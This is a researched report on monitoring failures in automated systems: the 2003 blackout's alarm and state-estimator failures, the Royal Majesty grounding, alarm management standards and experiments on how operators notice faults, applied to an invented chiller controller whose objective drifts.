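Looking up the line that AEP had asked about would not have confirmed that it had disconnected, because its breakers had closed again by then. A wider search at 15:19 would have shown that the Chamberlin-Harding line had been out for 14 minutes.

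### What changed the operators' minds

At 15:42 one of the transmission operators called computer support. "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers," he said, adding that people had been calling to report trips that did not appear in the event log. He said, "I think we've got something seriously sick." The call is the earliest evidence that anyone in the control room had recognised a fault in the monitoring system.

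Judging by his words, he was persuaded because what several callers told him conflicted with an unchanging log. The lights at FirstEnergy's control facility also flickered at 15:42, according to IT World Canada, which may have been another cue. The Task Force writes in one passage that the support staff told the operators about the alarm failure, but elsewhere that an operator told the support staff. The quoted call supports the second version.

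AEP called three minutes later with a report that the operators could check using a part of the system that still worked. The breaker positions confirmed that Star-South Canton was out. At about the same time, the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system.

Even then, FirstEnergy's operators did not grasp the whole situation. PJM, which coordinated AEP's part of the grid, warned at 15:56 that the Sammis-Star line was overloaded. FirstEnergy could not confirm this, partly because it was using a higher rating for the line than everyone else. Its operators still thought the main trouble was elsewhere, and one said that AEP "must have lost some major stuff".

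NERC says the operators took more than 90 minutes to suspect a problem with the alarms, although the 15:42 call came only 88 minutes after the last alarm. The alarm processor had failed several times before, though in different ways, so another failure should have seemed plausible to them. But FirstEnergy had no procedure for telling operators about such failures, and had never used a simulator to train them for emergencies.

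### The regional coordinator's state estimator

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, was also supposed to be watching the grid, which it oversaw across many companies. One of its main tools was a state estimator, a program that computes the condition of the whole grid from a limited set of imperfect measurements.

The usual method is to find the state that best fits the measurements:

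$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_x\sum_i\left(\frac{z_i-h_i(x)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

Here $x$ is the set of voltages across the grid, $z_i$ is the $i$-th measurement, $h_i(x)$ is the reading the grid model predicts for state $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the typical error of that measurement. The estimate $\hat{x}$ is the state with the smallest total mismatch.

The prediction $h_i$ depends on which lines are in service. Suppose two identical lines run side by side and one has tripped, so the meters read 600 and 0 megawatts. If the model still has both lines in service, it can only predict equal flows, and the best fit is 300 on each, which is wrong by 300 on both. A mismatch that large shows the model is wrong, but the coordinator can't tell from it alone what the grid is doing.

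MISO ran into this problem twice that day. At about 12:15 its estimator produced a large mismatch because the model still included a line that had just failed in another company's area. An analyst switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes, corrected the model and had a good solution by 13:00. He then forgot to switch the timer back on and went to lunch.

Someone noticed at about 14:40, but by then another line, Stuart-Atlanta, had tripped outside MISO's area, and the program failed again. A MISO operator mistakenly said the line was in service, and MISO did not confirm with PJM that it was out until shortly after 15:29.

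Without a good estimate, MISO could not run its contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of each important line or generator in turn. It got results again at 15:41, as the third FirstEnergy line was failing, and full automatic operation returned at about 16:04, two minutes before Sammis-Star tripped. A working analysis would have shown soon after 15:05 that FirstEnergy had lost its safety margin.

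MISO also received the raw data on FirstEnergy's breakers, including alarms when breakers opened. But its screens showed a breaker without the line it belonged to, so an operator had to look up the line. MISO's staff did not notice the Chamberlin-Harding failure until they reviewed the log that evening.

The two organisations' computer failures had different causes but overlapped. MISO's tools were effectively out of service for nearly three and a half hours, and FirstEnergy's alarms failed in the middle of that period. If either organisation had detected its own failure within a few minutes, it could have warned the other to watch more closely. MISO had also left much of the monitoring to its member companies, so it was a weaker second check than it appeared.

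### What an absence of alarms can prove

Silence is evidence of a healthy grid only if the alarm system is working and would respond to the fault in question. A little probability makes this precise. Let $w$ be the probability that the alarm system is working, and $c$ the probability that a working system would raise an alarm for a particular fault. If false alarms are negligible, then hearing nothing changes the odds of that fault as follows:

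$$\text{odds after silence}=\text{odds before}\times(1-wc).$$

With $c=1$, silence divides the odds of a fault by 100 if $w=0.99$, but only by 2 if $w=0.5$. After 14:14 FirstEnergy's alarm system was not working, so $w$ was zero and silence was no evidence against a fault, but the operators interpreted it as if $w$ were close to one.

The silence should have lowered the operators' confidence in the alarms. NERC points out that scores of routine alarms would normally have arrived during that hour and a half. If an average of 40 arrived at random every 90 minutes, a 20-minute gap would occur about once in 11 days. Real alarms come in bursts, so long gaps would be more common, but a timer set to go off after 20 minutes without an alarm would have prompted somebody to check the system at 14:34, half an hour before the first line was lost.

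For objective drift, the bigger difficulty is $c$. In the invented chiller plant, $c$ was zero because nobody had set an alarm on the number of starts. Even if the alarm system had been working perfectly, the operator could have learned nothing about wear from its silence.

### The monitoring rules that followed

In 2003 the grid's reliability rules were voluntary. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that mandatory rules topped the Task Force's 46 recommendations. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US grid, certified NERC in 2006 as the organisation responsible for reliability standards, and later approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted.

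Regulators took another decade to adopt a specific rule about failed alarm systems. FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standards* (2016) approved a requirement for an "alarm process monitor" that notifies operators when their alarm processor fails. The requirement took effect on 1 April 2018 under the order's timetable. NERC's *TOP-010-1* applies it to companies that operate transmission lines or balance supply and demand, and *IRO-018-1(i)* to regional coordinators. Both requirements appear to remain in force.

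The same order addressed problems like MISO's. Coordinators and transmission operators must have procedures for dealing with poor data and analysis, and must show operators the quality of the information they are using. NERC had rated a breach of the data requirement a medium risk, but FERC insisted on a high rating, while the alarm monitor requirement stayed at medium.

NERC's *IRO-002-5* also called for coordinators to run their monitoring and alarm systems over redundant infrastructure. Redundancy protects against broken hardware, but FirstEnergy had a standby server, and the stalled program was still stalled after it moved there.

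The alarm monitor rule leaves the monitor's design to each company. FirstEnergy's start-up checks confirmed that the alarm processor was running when it was producing no alarms. A monitor that only repeated this check would have missed the failure too. A better one would regularly send a test event through the alarm processor and warn the operators by a separate route if no alarm came out.

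## The grounding of the Royal Majesty in 1995

At 22:25 on 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 nautical miles (31 kilometres) from where its officers thought it was. The position on their screens had been drifting from the true one for 33 hours. Unlike the alarm program that FirstEnergy's operators relied on, which had stopped, the alarm that these officers relied on was working but could not respond to this fault.

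Nobody was hurt, and the ship returned to service two weeks later. The damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), is the main account.

### The bridge as a control room

The officer on watch supervised an autopilot from a central console. The navigator had programmed the route, which served as a moving setpoint. The autopilot compared the ship's reported position with the route and adjusted the heading to remove any difference, much as a level controller adjusts a valve. The manufacturer's manual described the navigator as an "overseer" and warned that he might lose interest if the system always worked.

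Unlike operators in most control rooms, officers on a ship's bridge can look out of the windows and check their position against buoys, lights and land, with help from lookouts. They also have one main quantity to follow, the ship's position, whereas a refinery operator may have hundreds. Both differences should have made the error easier to notice. The error grew over nine four-hour watches, so each of the three watch officers supervised the autopilot three times while the position was wrong.

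### How the ship left its track

The ship took its position from a Global Positioning System (GPS) receiver, normally accurate to about 100 metres. The antenna cable lay unsecured on the bridge roof. At 12:52 on 9 June, about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable came loose from the antenna and the satellite signal dropped out. The signal returned at 13:09 but failed permanently within three minutes. Investigators could not establish whether somebody had tripped over the cable or damaged it during maintenance.

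The receiver automatically switched to dead reckoning, an old method of estimating a position from the last known one:

$$\hat p(t)=p_0+\int_0^t v(s)\,ds.$$

Here $p_0$ is the last satellite position and $v(s)$ is the ship's velocity at time $s$, calculated from its compass heading and measured speed. This leaves out $c(s)$, the drift caused by wind and current. The true position $p(t)$ therefore moved away from the estimate by

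$$e(t)=p(t)-\hat p(t)=\int_0^t c(s)\,ds.$$

The wind blew from the east-north-east at about 16 knots. The NTSB estimated that the resulting current alone could carry the ship about 8 nautical miles a day to the west-south-west, and the wind also pushed against its high sides. Degani's *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty* estimates that the error grew by half a nautical mile an hour. At the ship's average speed of nearly 19 knots, this was equivalent to a heading error of only about a degree and a half.

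With a working GPS, the autopilot would have steered slightly into the wind to compensate. But it could correct only deviations in the reported position. It kept that dead-reckoned position within 200 metres of the planned track while the ship itself moved steadily west. In the leaking tank of section 1, the valve position revealed the leak that the controller was masking. Here the autopilot was not compensating for anything, so its steering gave no such clue.

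### The warnings that the receiver gave

The receiver chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch. Its small screen then displayed "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no satellite solution) for the rest of the voyage. These letters were about a sixth the size of the position digits (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002, *On Your Watch*). The receiver sat at the chart table, behind the console and a curtain. The receiver also closed a switch that could have sounded a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

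The autopilot received a warning too, because the receiver began marking its position data as invalid. However, the autopilot came from a different company, whose designers had not programmed it to read that marker. They expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send a blank or frozen position, or to stop sending. Instead, this receiver sent plausible, changing positions still labelled as GPS data. The NTSB blamed this partly on an industry data standard with no clear way to indicate dead reckoning, but concluded that the autopilot should have read the marker.

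An automatic logger at the back of the bridge also recorded the failure. For the rest of the voyage, it printed impossible courses and a constant speed of 12.7 knots. Investigators later used the printout to work out when the signal was lost.

The officers knew what the two abbreviations meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen them, even though they had been reading the position from the same screen every hour. According to Lützhöft and Dekker, the officers missed the abbreviations because they went to the receiver for a position, expected to find one, and found one.

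### Checks that used the same position

The officers relied mainly on the autopilot's position-fix alarm to detect bad GPS data. The autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded the alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. The check was useful while the receiver had satellites, because the two positions came from different methods. Once the receiver was dead reckoning as well, both calculations used the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed however large $e$ became. In the notation of section 3, the alarm was working ($w=1$), but its chance of responding to this fault was practically zero ($c=0$).

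The officers' experience misled them here. In earlier months the ship's superstructure had sometimes blocked the satellite signal for a few minutes. The reported position then jumped, which usually set off the alarm and made the map on the radar screen move about. The company moved the antenna in February 1995, and these episodes became much rarer. The officers had learned to associate bad GPS data with an alarm and a jumping map, and on this voyage they got neither. (Section 6 covers laboratory work on overtrust in reliable automation.)

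The crew's other routine checks also used the position reported by the receiver. Every hour the officer on watch plotted it on a paper chart. The radar screen used it to place a map of the planned route and the buoys, and a second alarm compared it with the route. The captain visited the bridge several times and saw that the chart and the screen agreed, but they would have agreed even if the position was wrong, because both relied on it.

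### The independent evidence

The bridge also had several sources of information that did not depend on the GPS receiver:

| Source | What it could have revealed | Why it did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, a receiver that used radio signals from land | The ship's correct position | The officers treated it as a backup |
| Depth sounder | Unexpectedly shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | Its alarm was still at the harbour setting of 0 metres instead of 3 |
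| Radar echoes | Nantucket Island, in a place where the officers expected open sea | The radar in use had a range setting of 6 miles, and the second radar was off |
| Buoys, lights and the colour of the water | That the ship was outside the Boston traffic lanes | The officers misidentified or discounted what they and the lookouts saw |
| Radio calls from two fishing boats | That a cruise ship was in the wrong place, over an hour and a half before the grounding | The calls did not name the ship or sound urgent |

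The evidence about the Loran-C is contradictory. The chief officer testified that he compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found a difference of about one mile. According to Degani, the real error at 17:00 was 14 miles. The Loran-C gave the right position after the grounding, and investigators found no sign of an earlier malfunction. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

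Lützhöft and Dekker reply that it is hard to judge a position error from two sets of coordinates without plotting them. That is a good explanation for missing a small error, but it is less convincing for one of 14 miles, because in that direction and at that latitude the longitude readings would have differed by more than a quarter of a degree.

### How the officers explained the sightings

As an independent check on the ship's position, the captain asked his officers to tell him when they saw the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. At about 18:45 the chief officer found a radar echo exactly where the map placed this buoy, and the ship passed it at 19:20. The echo probably came from a different buoy, about 15 miles to the west-south-west. By coincidence, the error in the ship's plotted position at that time matched the distance and direction between the two buoys.

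The buoys' lights flashed in different patterns, but glare from the setting sun prevented the chief officer from identifying the buoy by eye. He probably believed he had confirmed the ship's position by a second method. The radar echo was independent of the GPS, but he identified the buoy by comparing the echo with a map that relied on the GPS.

The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket and not normally visible from the traffic lanes. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. He never saw the next buoy in the lanes, but told the captain that he had. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. The captain thought the second officer had seen the buoy himself, but his answer was based on the GPS.

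The NTSB included the second officer's inaction in the probable cause, along with overreliance on automation, inadequate training and poor design of the bridge system. Lützhöft and Dekker object that such accounts amount to blaming people for not trying hard enough. They argue that the second officer was sure of his position and interpreted each report to fit it. Lookouts report many harmless things, and he may have taken a report that the ship had passed the buoy to mean only that it had reached the buoy's location.

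This defence is reasonable for the radio calls. The fishermen gave a position about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was, and even the NTSB thought it reasonable that he did not respond. The defence is weaker for the evening as a whole. He needed one explanation for the strange lights and another for the missing buoy, whereas a wrong GPS position would have explained both. The captain had also instructed officers in writing to call him if they failed to see a navigation mark on time.

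Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, and again the second officer did nothing. At 22:20 the ship swerved unexpectedly. The captain ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar, set to a range of 12 miles, and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard right turn, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could carry it out.

### A check with its own inputs

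The autopilot's failure to detect the error follows from how feedback works. If $r$ is the planned position, the autopilot steers so that $\hat p\approx r$. The ship is then really at

$$p=\hat p+e\approx r+e.$$

The difference between $\hat p$ and $r$ is nearly zero for any value of $e$, and so is the difference between $\hat p$ and another estimate made from the same compass and speed readings. Similarly, a control room operator who compares a controller only with its own inputs cannot discover an error in those inputs or in a target derived from them.

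An independent measurement can reveal the error. Suppose that a second instrument reads $m=p+n$, where $n$ is its own error. Then

$$m-\hat p=e+n,$$

and the discrepancy stands out once $e$ is large compared with the usual size of $n$. Near Bermuda, the navigator expected the GPS and Loran-C positions to differ by up to a mile. Suppose that an alarm had sounded whenever they differed by more than 2 miles. If $e$ grew steadily at half a mile an hour, it would have passed 3 miles after about six hours. The alarm would then have sounded even if an error of one mile in the Loran-C had partly hidden the difference. That would have been around 19:00 on the first evening, 27 hours before the grounding.

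The NTSB concluded that an automatic comparison of this kind might have prevented the accident, and recommended that bridge systems include one. It also wanted critical alarms to continue until somebody silenced them.

A second instrument may be independent of the first for one fault but not for another. Another GPS receiver with its own antenna would have exposed the broken cable, but false satellite signals could mislead both receivers. Attackers now send such signals deliberately, a practice called spoofing. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022) describes a monitor that works out the ship's position by matching radar echoes to the shoreline and buoys on a chart, then tests statistically whether the satellite position has begun to diverge from the radar position. The monitor detected a spoofing attack in data from sea trials in a Danish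 archipelago. It needs charted features within radar range, so it could not replace the Loran-C in mid-ocean.

People can make a similar comparison themselves. The Nautical Institute's *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing* advises crews in coastal waters to compare the electronic chart with radar and with what they can see. Training seems to help. In a bridge-simulator experiment reported in *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incident* (2026), seafarers who had received situational awareness training completed a higher proportion of passages safely during spoofing attacks.

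### How far the case applies to objectives

The Royal Majesty's autopilot had the right objective, which was to follow the planned route to Boston. In the terms of section 1, the measured state $x$ was wrong but the cost $\ell$ was correct, so the fault was much closer to sensor drift than to objective drift. The accident is good evidence that trained people can miss a slowly growing gap for many hours while their usual checks look normal, but it provides no evidence about how or how often objectives go wrong.

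The officers also had several instruments that could measure the ship's true position. As section 1 noted, objective drift has no such instrument.

In the invented chiller plant, a manager who checks the controller by looking at the temperatures and the electricity bill is like an officer plotting GPS readings on a chart, except that the manager's readings are correct. A second electricity meter would agree with the first, so independent instruments are not enough if they measure only what the controller already optimizes. The manager needs information about something outside the objective, such as the number of chiller starts. A mechanic who regularly inspects the compressors might find the wear even if nobody had thought to count the starts.

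## What the alarm management standards can detect

The process industries now have detailed rules for alarm systems, written largely to prevent alarm overload like that at Milford Haven. The rules also govern which conditions warrant an alarm, so they affect whether the system would alert an operator to a controller that has begun to optimize the wrong objective.

### Three related documents

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body based in Britain, published Publication 191, a guide to alarm systems, in 1999. The guide drew heavily on the research for HSE mentioned in section 2. The fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, came out in November 2024.

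The International Society of Automation (ISA) followed in 2009 with a formal standard, ISA-18.2, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted into an international standard, IEC 62682, in 2014. ISA started from the IEC text for its second edition, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), and IEC then included some of the changes in its *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). IEC also tried to keep its terms consistent with EEMUA's, so a plant that follows one of the three documents is probably close to following the others.

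ISA's committee was starting on another revision in late 2022, but ISA still lists the 2016 edition as its standard.

### The definition of an alarm

ISA and IEC both define an alarm as an audible or visible signal that alerts the operator to an "equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response". ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), a technical report that accompanies the standard, contains this wording. Under this definition, a signal is an alarm only if something is abnormal, the operator must respond, and the time to respond is limited.

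Many signals in a control room fail at least one of these. exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm?*, an article from a consultancy that works on alarm systems, gives the example of a message that an automated sequence has completed a step, which is only for information. A message meant for a maintenance technician or a process engineer also fails, because an alarm is defined as being for the operator. A signal fails too if the operator's action is not urgent or the consequence of doing nothing is not imminent. HSE likewise wants every alarm to have a defined response, with enough time to carry it out.

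The definition is strict because control rooms like Milford Haven's had been using the alarm list to tell operators everything they might want to know.

### How a company chooses its alarms

The ISA and IEC standards organize alarm management as a life cycle. A company first writes an alarm philosophy, a document that sets out its rules for alarms. Engineers then identify possible alarms, review each one, design the approved ones in detail and put them into service. Operation and maintenance follow. Meanwhile, the company measures the alarm system's performance, controls changes to it and periodically audits the whole process.

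In this review, called rationalization, a team compares each candidate alarm with the philosophy to decide what an operator will hear. According to ISA, the team determines the value that triggers the alarm, the consequence if nobody acts, the action the operator should take, the alarm's priority and its class (a group of alarms that share requirements such as testing and training). For the flare drum at Milford Haven, the consequence would have been liquid in a pipe built for gas, and the action might have been to find the inflow and stop it. If the team cannot name an action, the candidate should not become an alarm.

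Rationalization is good at removing unnecessary alarms but much less likely to identify a new one that nobody has thought of, because the team works through a list of candidates from the identification stage. IEC gives examples of ways to draw up that list but does not require any particular one. In practice, candidates tend to come from hazard studies, past incidents and equipment suppliers' advice.

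### The response timeline

IEC explains the demand for a timely response with a timeline. A measurement moves away from its normal value and crosses the alarm setpoint, the value that triggers the alarm. (It is also called the "alarm limit", which avoids confusion with a controller's setpoint.) If nobody acts, the measurement eventually reaches the consequence threshold, where the harm occurs. The allowable response time is the longest the operator can take to act after the alarm and still avoid the harm. *E.2 Terms*, a glossary from the OPC Foundation, which standardizes industrial data exchange, gives IEC's definition of this and many related terms.

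For a measurement that rises steadily, the allowable response time is roughly

$$T=\frac{L_c-L_a}{r}-\tau,$$

where $L_a$ is the alarm limit, $L_c$ is the consequence threshold, $r$ is the rate of rise and $\tau$ is how long the process takes to react to the correction.

Suppose a vessel has an alarm at 80 °C and suffers damage at 90 °C, and extra cooling takes 4 minutes to work. If the vessel warms by 0.5 °C a minute, the operator has 16 minutes to notice the alarm, work out the cause and act. At 2 °C a minute, the operator has only 1 minute. That is too little time to rely on a person, so the plant needs a lower alarm limit or an automatic shutdown.

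If the vessel instead warms by 0.5 °C a week, the operator has almost 20 weeks to respond. Somebody should deal with the problem, but it is hard to call the response urgent, so a strict team would reject the alarm. The definition therefore suits problems that leave the operator perhaps several minutes to several hours to respond, and objective drift usually develops much more slowly.

### The rate targets and the evidence for them

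The documents also limit how many alarms an operator should receive. In 1999 EEMUA set a goal of less than one alarm per ten minutes, and considered two manageable and five probably too many. The common target of roughly 150 to 300 alarms a day comes from these rates, since one per ten minutes is 144 a day and two is 288. For the first ten minutes after an upset, EEMUA called fewer than ten alarms manageable and more than 20 "hard to cope with".

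Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers*, a reprint of a trade article from 2016, gives a typical table of targets, which companies often copy from the three documents. The second column of figures shows when a company should step in:

| Measure, for one operator | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | under 288 | over 432 |
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1 to 2 | over 3 |
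| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | under 1% | over 5% |
| Time in alarm flood | under 1% | over 5% |

An alarm flood starts with a ten-minute period that has more than ten new alarms and lasts until a period has fewer than five, according to Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips*. A limit of one percent of the time in flood amounts to about seven hours in a 30-day month. Alarm systems need this separate target because they can have a good average alarm rate and still have very bad hours. Thousands of alarms a day are common in the chemical industry, and a badly run system can have more than 250 in its worst ten minutes, which is close to the rate before the explosion at Milford Haven.

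The original figures had little experimental support. David Strobhar, a human factors engineer who helps run the Center for Operator Performance, an industry research group, says in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* that EEMUA's targets rested generally on consensus estimates, and that ISA essentially adopted the same numbers. Some experienced engineers thought the targets unrealistic. Honeywell's *Best Practices in Alarm Management* (2009) describes a survey of 37 operator consoles that their complaint prompted. The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation, but the median was 1.77, so at least half were already below two. The survey shows that plants can reach the target, but it doesn't establish that the target is right.

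The Center then paid for experiments at Louisiana State University. In the first, Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, had students run a simulated pipeline. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, which Strobhar wrote with the university's Craig Harvey, reports that the students responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, and clearly more slowly at 20. A 2015 journal version of Uhack's study, with the same title, recommended a maximum of one alarm a minute.

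The second experiment in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp, 2011) tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators. For an hour, they faced between 15 and 30 alarms every ten minutes, most of them low priority. They took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, when a queue began to form. At 26 seconds each, 30 alarms take 13 minutes, so an operator handling them one at a time could not have finished in ten. The operators kept up with the high and medium priority alarms by spending less time on the low priority ones.

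Strobhar and Harvey conclude that the official targets are conservative. That seems fair for a short upset, but the participants had nothing to do except answer alarms, whereas real operators also adjust the process, talk to colleagues and fill in logs. The experiments also measured how quickly and accurately people handle the alarms they receive. They provide no evidence about whether an operator with a quiet alarm system notices a problem that has no alarm. (Section 6 turns to experiments on noticing faults.)

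### Testing the chiller starts

The invented chiller plant in section 1 is a useful test of these rules. Its controller gradually raised chiller starts from 4 to 8 a day over 20 weeks because its objective didn't include wear. The three documents cover the process industries, so the owner of a large building might not have to follow them. But IEC names refrigeration machines as an example of packaged systems, self-contained units whose alarms can appear in the main control room. The test assumes that the owner applies the rules conscientiously.

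A team listing what could go wrong with a cooling plant probably wouldn't propose an alarm for frequent chiller starts. They would readily think of warm water, a failed pump or a refrigerant leak, but a chiller that starts when the controller signals it to is working properly. Many chillers have a timer that prevents them from restarting too soon, but eight starts spread over a day would not trigger it.

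A mechanic who had recently replaced a worn compressor might suggest an alarm on compressor starts. Otherwise, such an alarm is unlikely, because the people who write the alarm list may be the same people who left wear out of the objective, or may have learned about the plant from them. Like the officers' checks on the Royal Majesty, the alarm list is a useful check on the objective only if it does not omit the same things.

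**Would the review justify the alarm?** Suppose the mechanic does propose it. The consequence to be avoided is early replacement of the chillers. If replacing them costs 300,000 euros and each start causes 15 euros of wear, they last for 20,000 starts, which is nearly 14 years at 4 starts a day and nearly 7 years at 8 starts a day. The loss is real, but the chillers would not need replacing for years, and waiting a month to act costs the owner about 600 euros.

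The operator's response is also unclear. The operator might be able to return the plant to its baseline controller, but would be unlikely to do so overnight because of one busy day. The sensible action is to ask an engineer to review the controller's objective, which can wait a few days. By exida's tests, the proposed signal is not urgent and is meant for someone other than the operator.

A more lenient team could still accept the alarm, because ISA counts equipment reliability among the things that rationalization should improve, which makes wear a legitimate consequence. But the alarm would get a low priority, since priority depends on how serious the consequence is and how soon it arrives. In the second Louisiana experiment, operators neglected low-priority alarms when they were busy.

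Whether the alarm goes off depends on its limit. Suppose the team wants to avoid false alarms and sets the limit at 12 starts a day, three times the original rate. Suppose also that the daily count varies around its average, mainly because of the weather, in a bell-shaped pattern with a standard deviation of 1.5. The chance of any alarm during the 20 weeks is then about 2 percent. If the controller settles at an average of 8 starts a day, the alarm will go off only about once in two years. If the starts instead keep increasing at the same pace, the first alarm will probably come around week 29, after nearly 600 unnecessary starts.

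A limit of 7 would be far more sensitive. Without drift, the alarm would sound about once every 100 days. With the drift, it would have an even chance of sounding within the first month or so. But an operator who investigated would find eight starts on a warm day and every chiller working properly. The next day's count would probably be back within the limit, and the operator would have no reason to look further.

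By week 20 this alarm would go off on nearly two days in three. Staff at a plant that follows the standards look for frequently occurring alarms and for nuisance alarms, which IEC defines as alarms that sound excessively or unnecessarily, or that fail to clear after the operator responds. Whoever handled this alarm might ask why the chillers were starting so often and find the fault in the objective. Or they might raise the limit to 12, which would improve the monthly alarm figures without fixing the objective.

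The difficulty arises partly because a simple alarm compares one day's count with a fixed number and does not use earlier days' counts. Control charts (section 10) pool many days and can detect much slower trends.

### Calculated alarms and alerts

This test may understate what the standards can detect, because it uses the crudest kind of alarm. IEC allows alarms based on a model of the process, and its terms include alarms on calculated values, statistics and a controller's output. An alarm on the controller's output would help with masking. In the leaking tank of section 1, an alarm set to sound when the inlet valve opened beyond 60 percent would have gone off as soon as the leak passed 2 litres a second, well before the level began to fall for good.

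The standards also cover messages less urgent than alarms. IEC defines an alert as a notice of a condition that can require evaluation "when time allows", which fits the chiller starts much better. ISA's standard has a similar definition, but exida points out that it offered no further guidance on handling alerts. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) now provides that guidance for alerts and other notices, including those that the system sends to people other than the operator. EEMUA's fourth edition also treats alerts separately from alarms.

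The chiller plant's owner could set such an alert to tell the maintenance engineer whenever the chillers averaged more than 6 starts a day over a week. Averaging over seven days would reduce the standard deviation from 1.5 to about 0.6 if the days were independent, so false alerts would be rare, and the drift would cross the limit at about week ten. Hot spells last several days, so the real reduction would be smaller. Even so, the alert would halve the time the problem went unnoticed, and it would reach somebody who could act on it.

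I think this answers most of the objection about urgency.

 It does less about omission, because somebody still has to decide that chiller starts are worth counting and what number of them is normal.

### Fewer alarms and spare attention

The standards might also help indirectly. ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024) warns that nuisance alarms can impair an operator's awareness of abnormal situations, so removing them should leave more attention for everything else. An earlier HSE survey found about five alarms per ten minutes. If each alarm takes 19 seconds, cutting the rate to one per ten minutes would free about an hour in an eight-hour shift.

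Operators might not spend the hour studying trends, however, and they may lose information when alarms are removed. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton et al. reviewed published attempts to reduce alarms and found them less successful than engineers had expected, apparently because of this loss. In their own experiment, people picked out relevant alarms from a stream. They did better when the alarms came more slowly, but it made no difference whether 2, 6 or 10 percent of the alarms were relevant. This supports removing alarms to slow the stream, but not the common assumption that the important ones will then stand out.

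Meeting EEMUA's recommendations may mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten, according to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms*, and organisations struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of what the plant is doing. A frequent message about a chiller starting would be among the first cut. It is useless as an alarm, but an operator who heard it every day for months might notice it becoming more common.

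### Monitoring the alarm system instead of the plant

Both standards require companies to keep monitoring after the alarms are in service, but the scope of this monitoring limits how much it can catch of what the earlier stages missed. ISA defines monitoring as measuring the performance of the alarm system. Its 2022 technical report on monitoring leaves out the analysis of control system data, process data and operator actions, except to note how they relate to the alarm figures. IEC similarly excludes non-alarm event data, such as a log of chiller starts.

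This division of labour is reasonable for a standard about alarms, but it means that good results are weak evidence about the state of the plant. A system that produces no alarms meets every target in the table above, so FirstEnergy's alarm processor would have met them all during the hour and a half it was frozen.

ISA expects companies to read the alarm figures together with data from the process historian, the database where a plant stores its past measurements. The chiller plant's historian would probably contain the time of every start. An engineer could count the starts in a few minutes, but neither standard assigns anyone that job.

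## Experiments on how people notice faults in automated systems

When no alarm covers a fault and nobody is assigned to search the plant's records for it, somebody has to notice it unprompted. For decades, psychologists have studied how well people do this, mostly with simulated aircraft and more recently with simulated plants.

### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation gives operators the work they do worst. Designers automate whatever they can, which leaves people mainly to watch the automation and take over when it fails. She cited vigilance experiments, which test how long people can attend to a display on which very little happens, and concluded that even a highly motivated person can manage only about half an hour. The plant therefore needs alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log is a common remedy,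 but people can write down numbers without taking them in, much as the officers of the Royal Majesty did every hour.

Taking over is difficult for a different reason. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack this experience. (Lost practice comes up again in section 8, at the ENEOS chemical plant.)

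She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. But nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she also wanted training to teach general strategies. This limit matters for objective drift because an instructor who knew what an objective left out would presumably get the objective fixed instead of training people to notice the omission.

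### Controlling and watching

Bainbridge's paper makes its argument without an experiment, but Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, had already tested whether people notice faults better when they control a system or when they only watch it. Five student pilots either used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. From time to time, the controls suddenly switched from mainly setting the cursor's speed to mainly setting its acceleration, which is harder to manage. The pilots had six seconds to press a trigger if they noticed the change.

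People reacted more slowly when they were only watching than when they were controlling, but they caught more of the changes. With no other task to do, they detected an average of 69 percent while watching and 48 percent while controlling. They also gave slightly more false alarms while watching. After allowing for the false alarms, Wickens and Kessel judged people in control to be faster and only slightly less accurate.

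People who control a system by hand have extra evidence of a fault, because they can feel their hand working differently. But they may also mask the fault, as an automatic controller can, by adapting so well that the cursor stays on target and nothing looks wrong.

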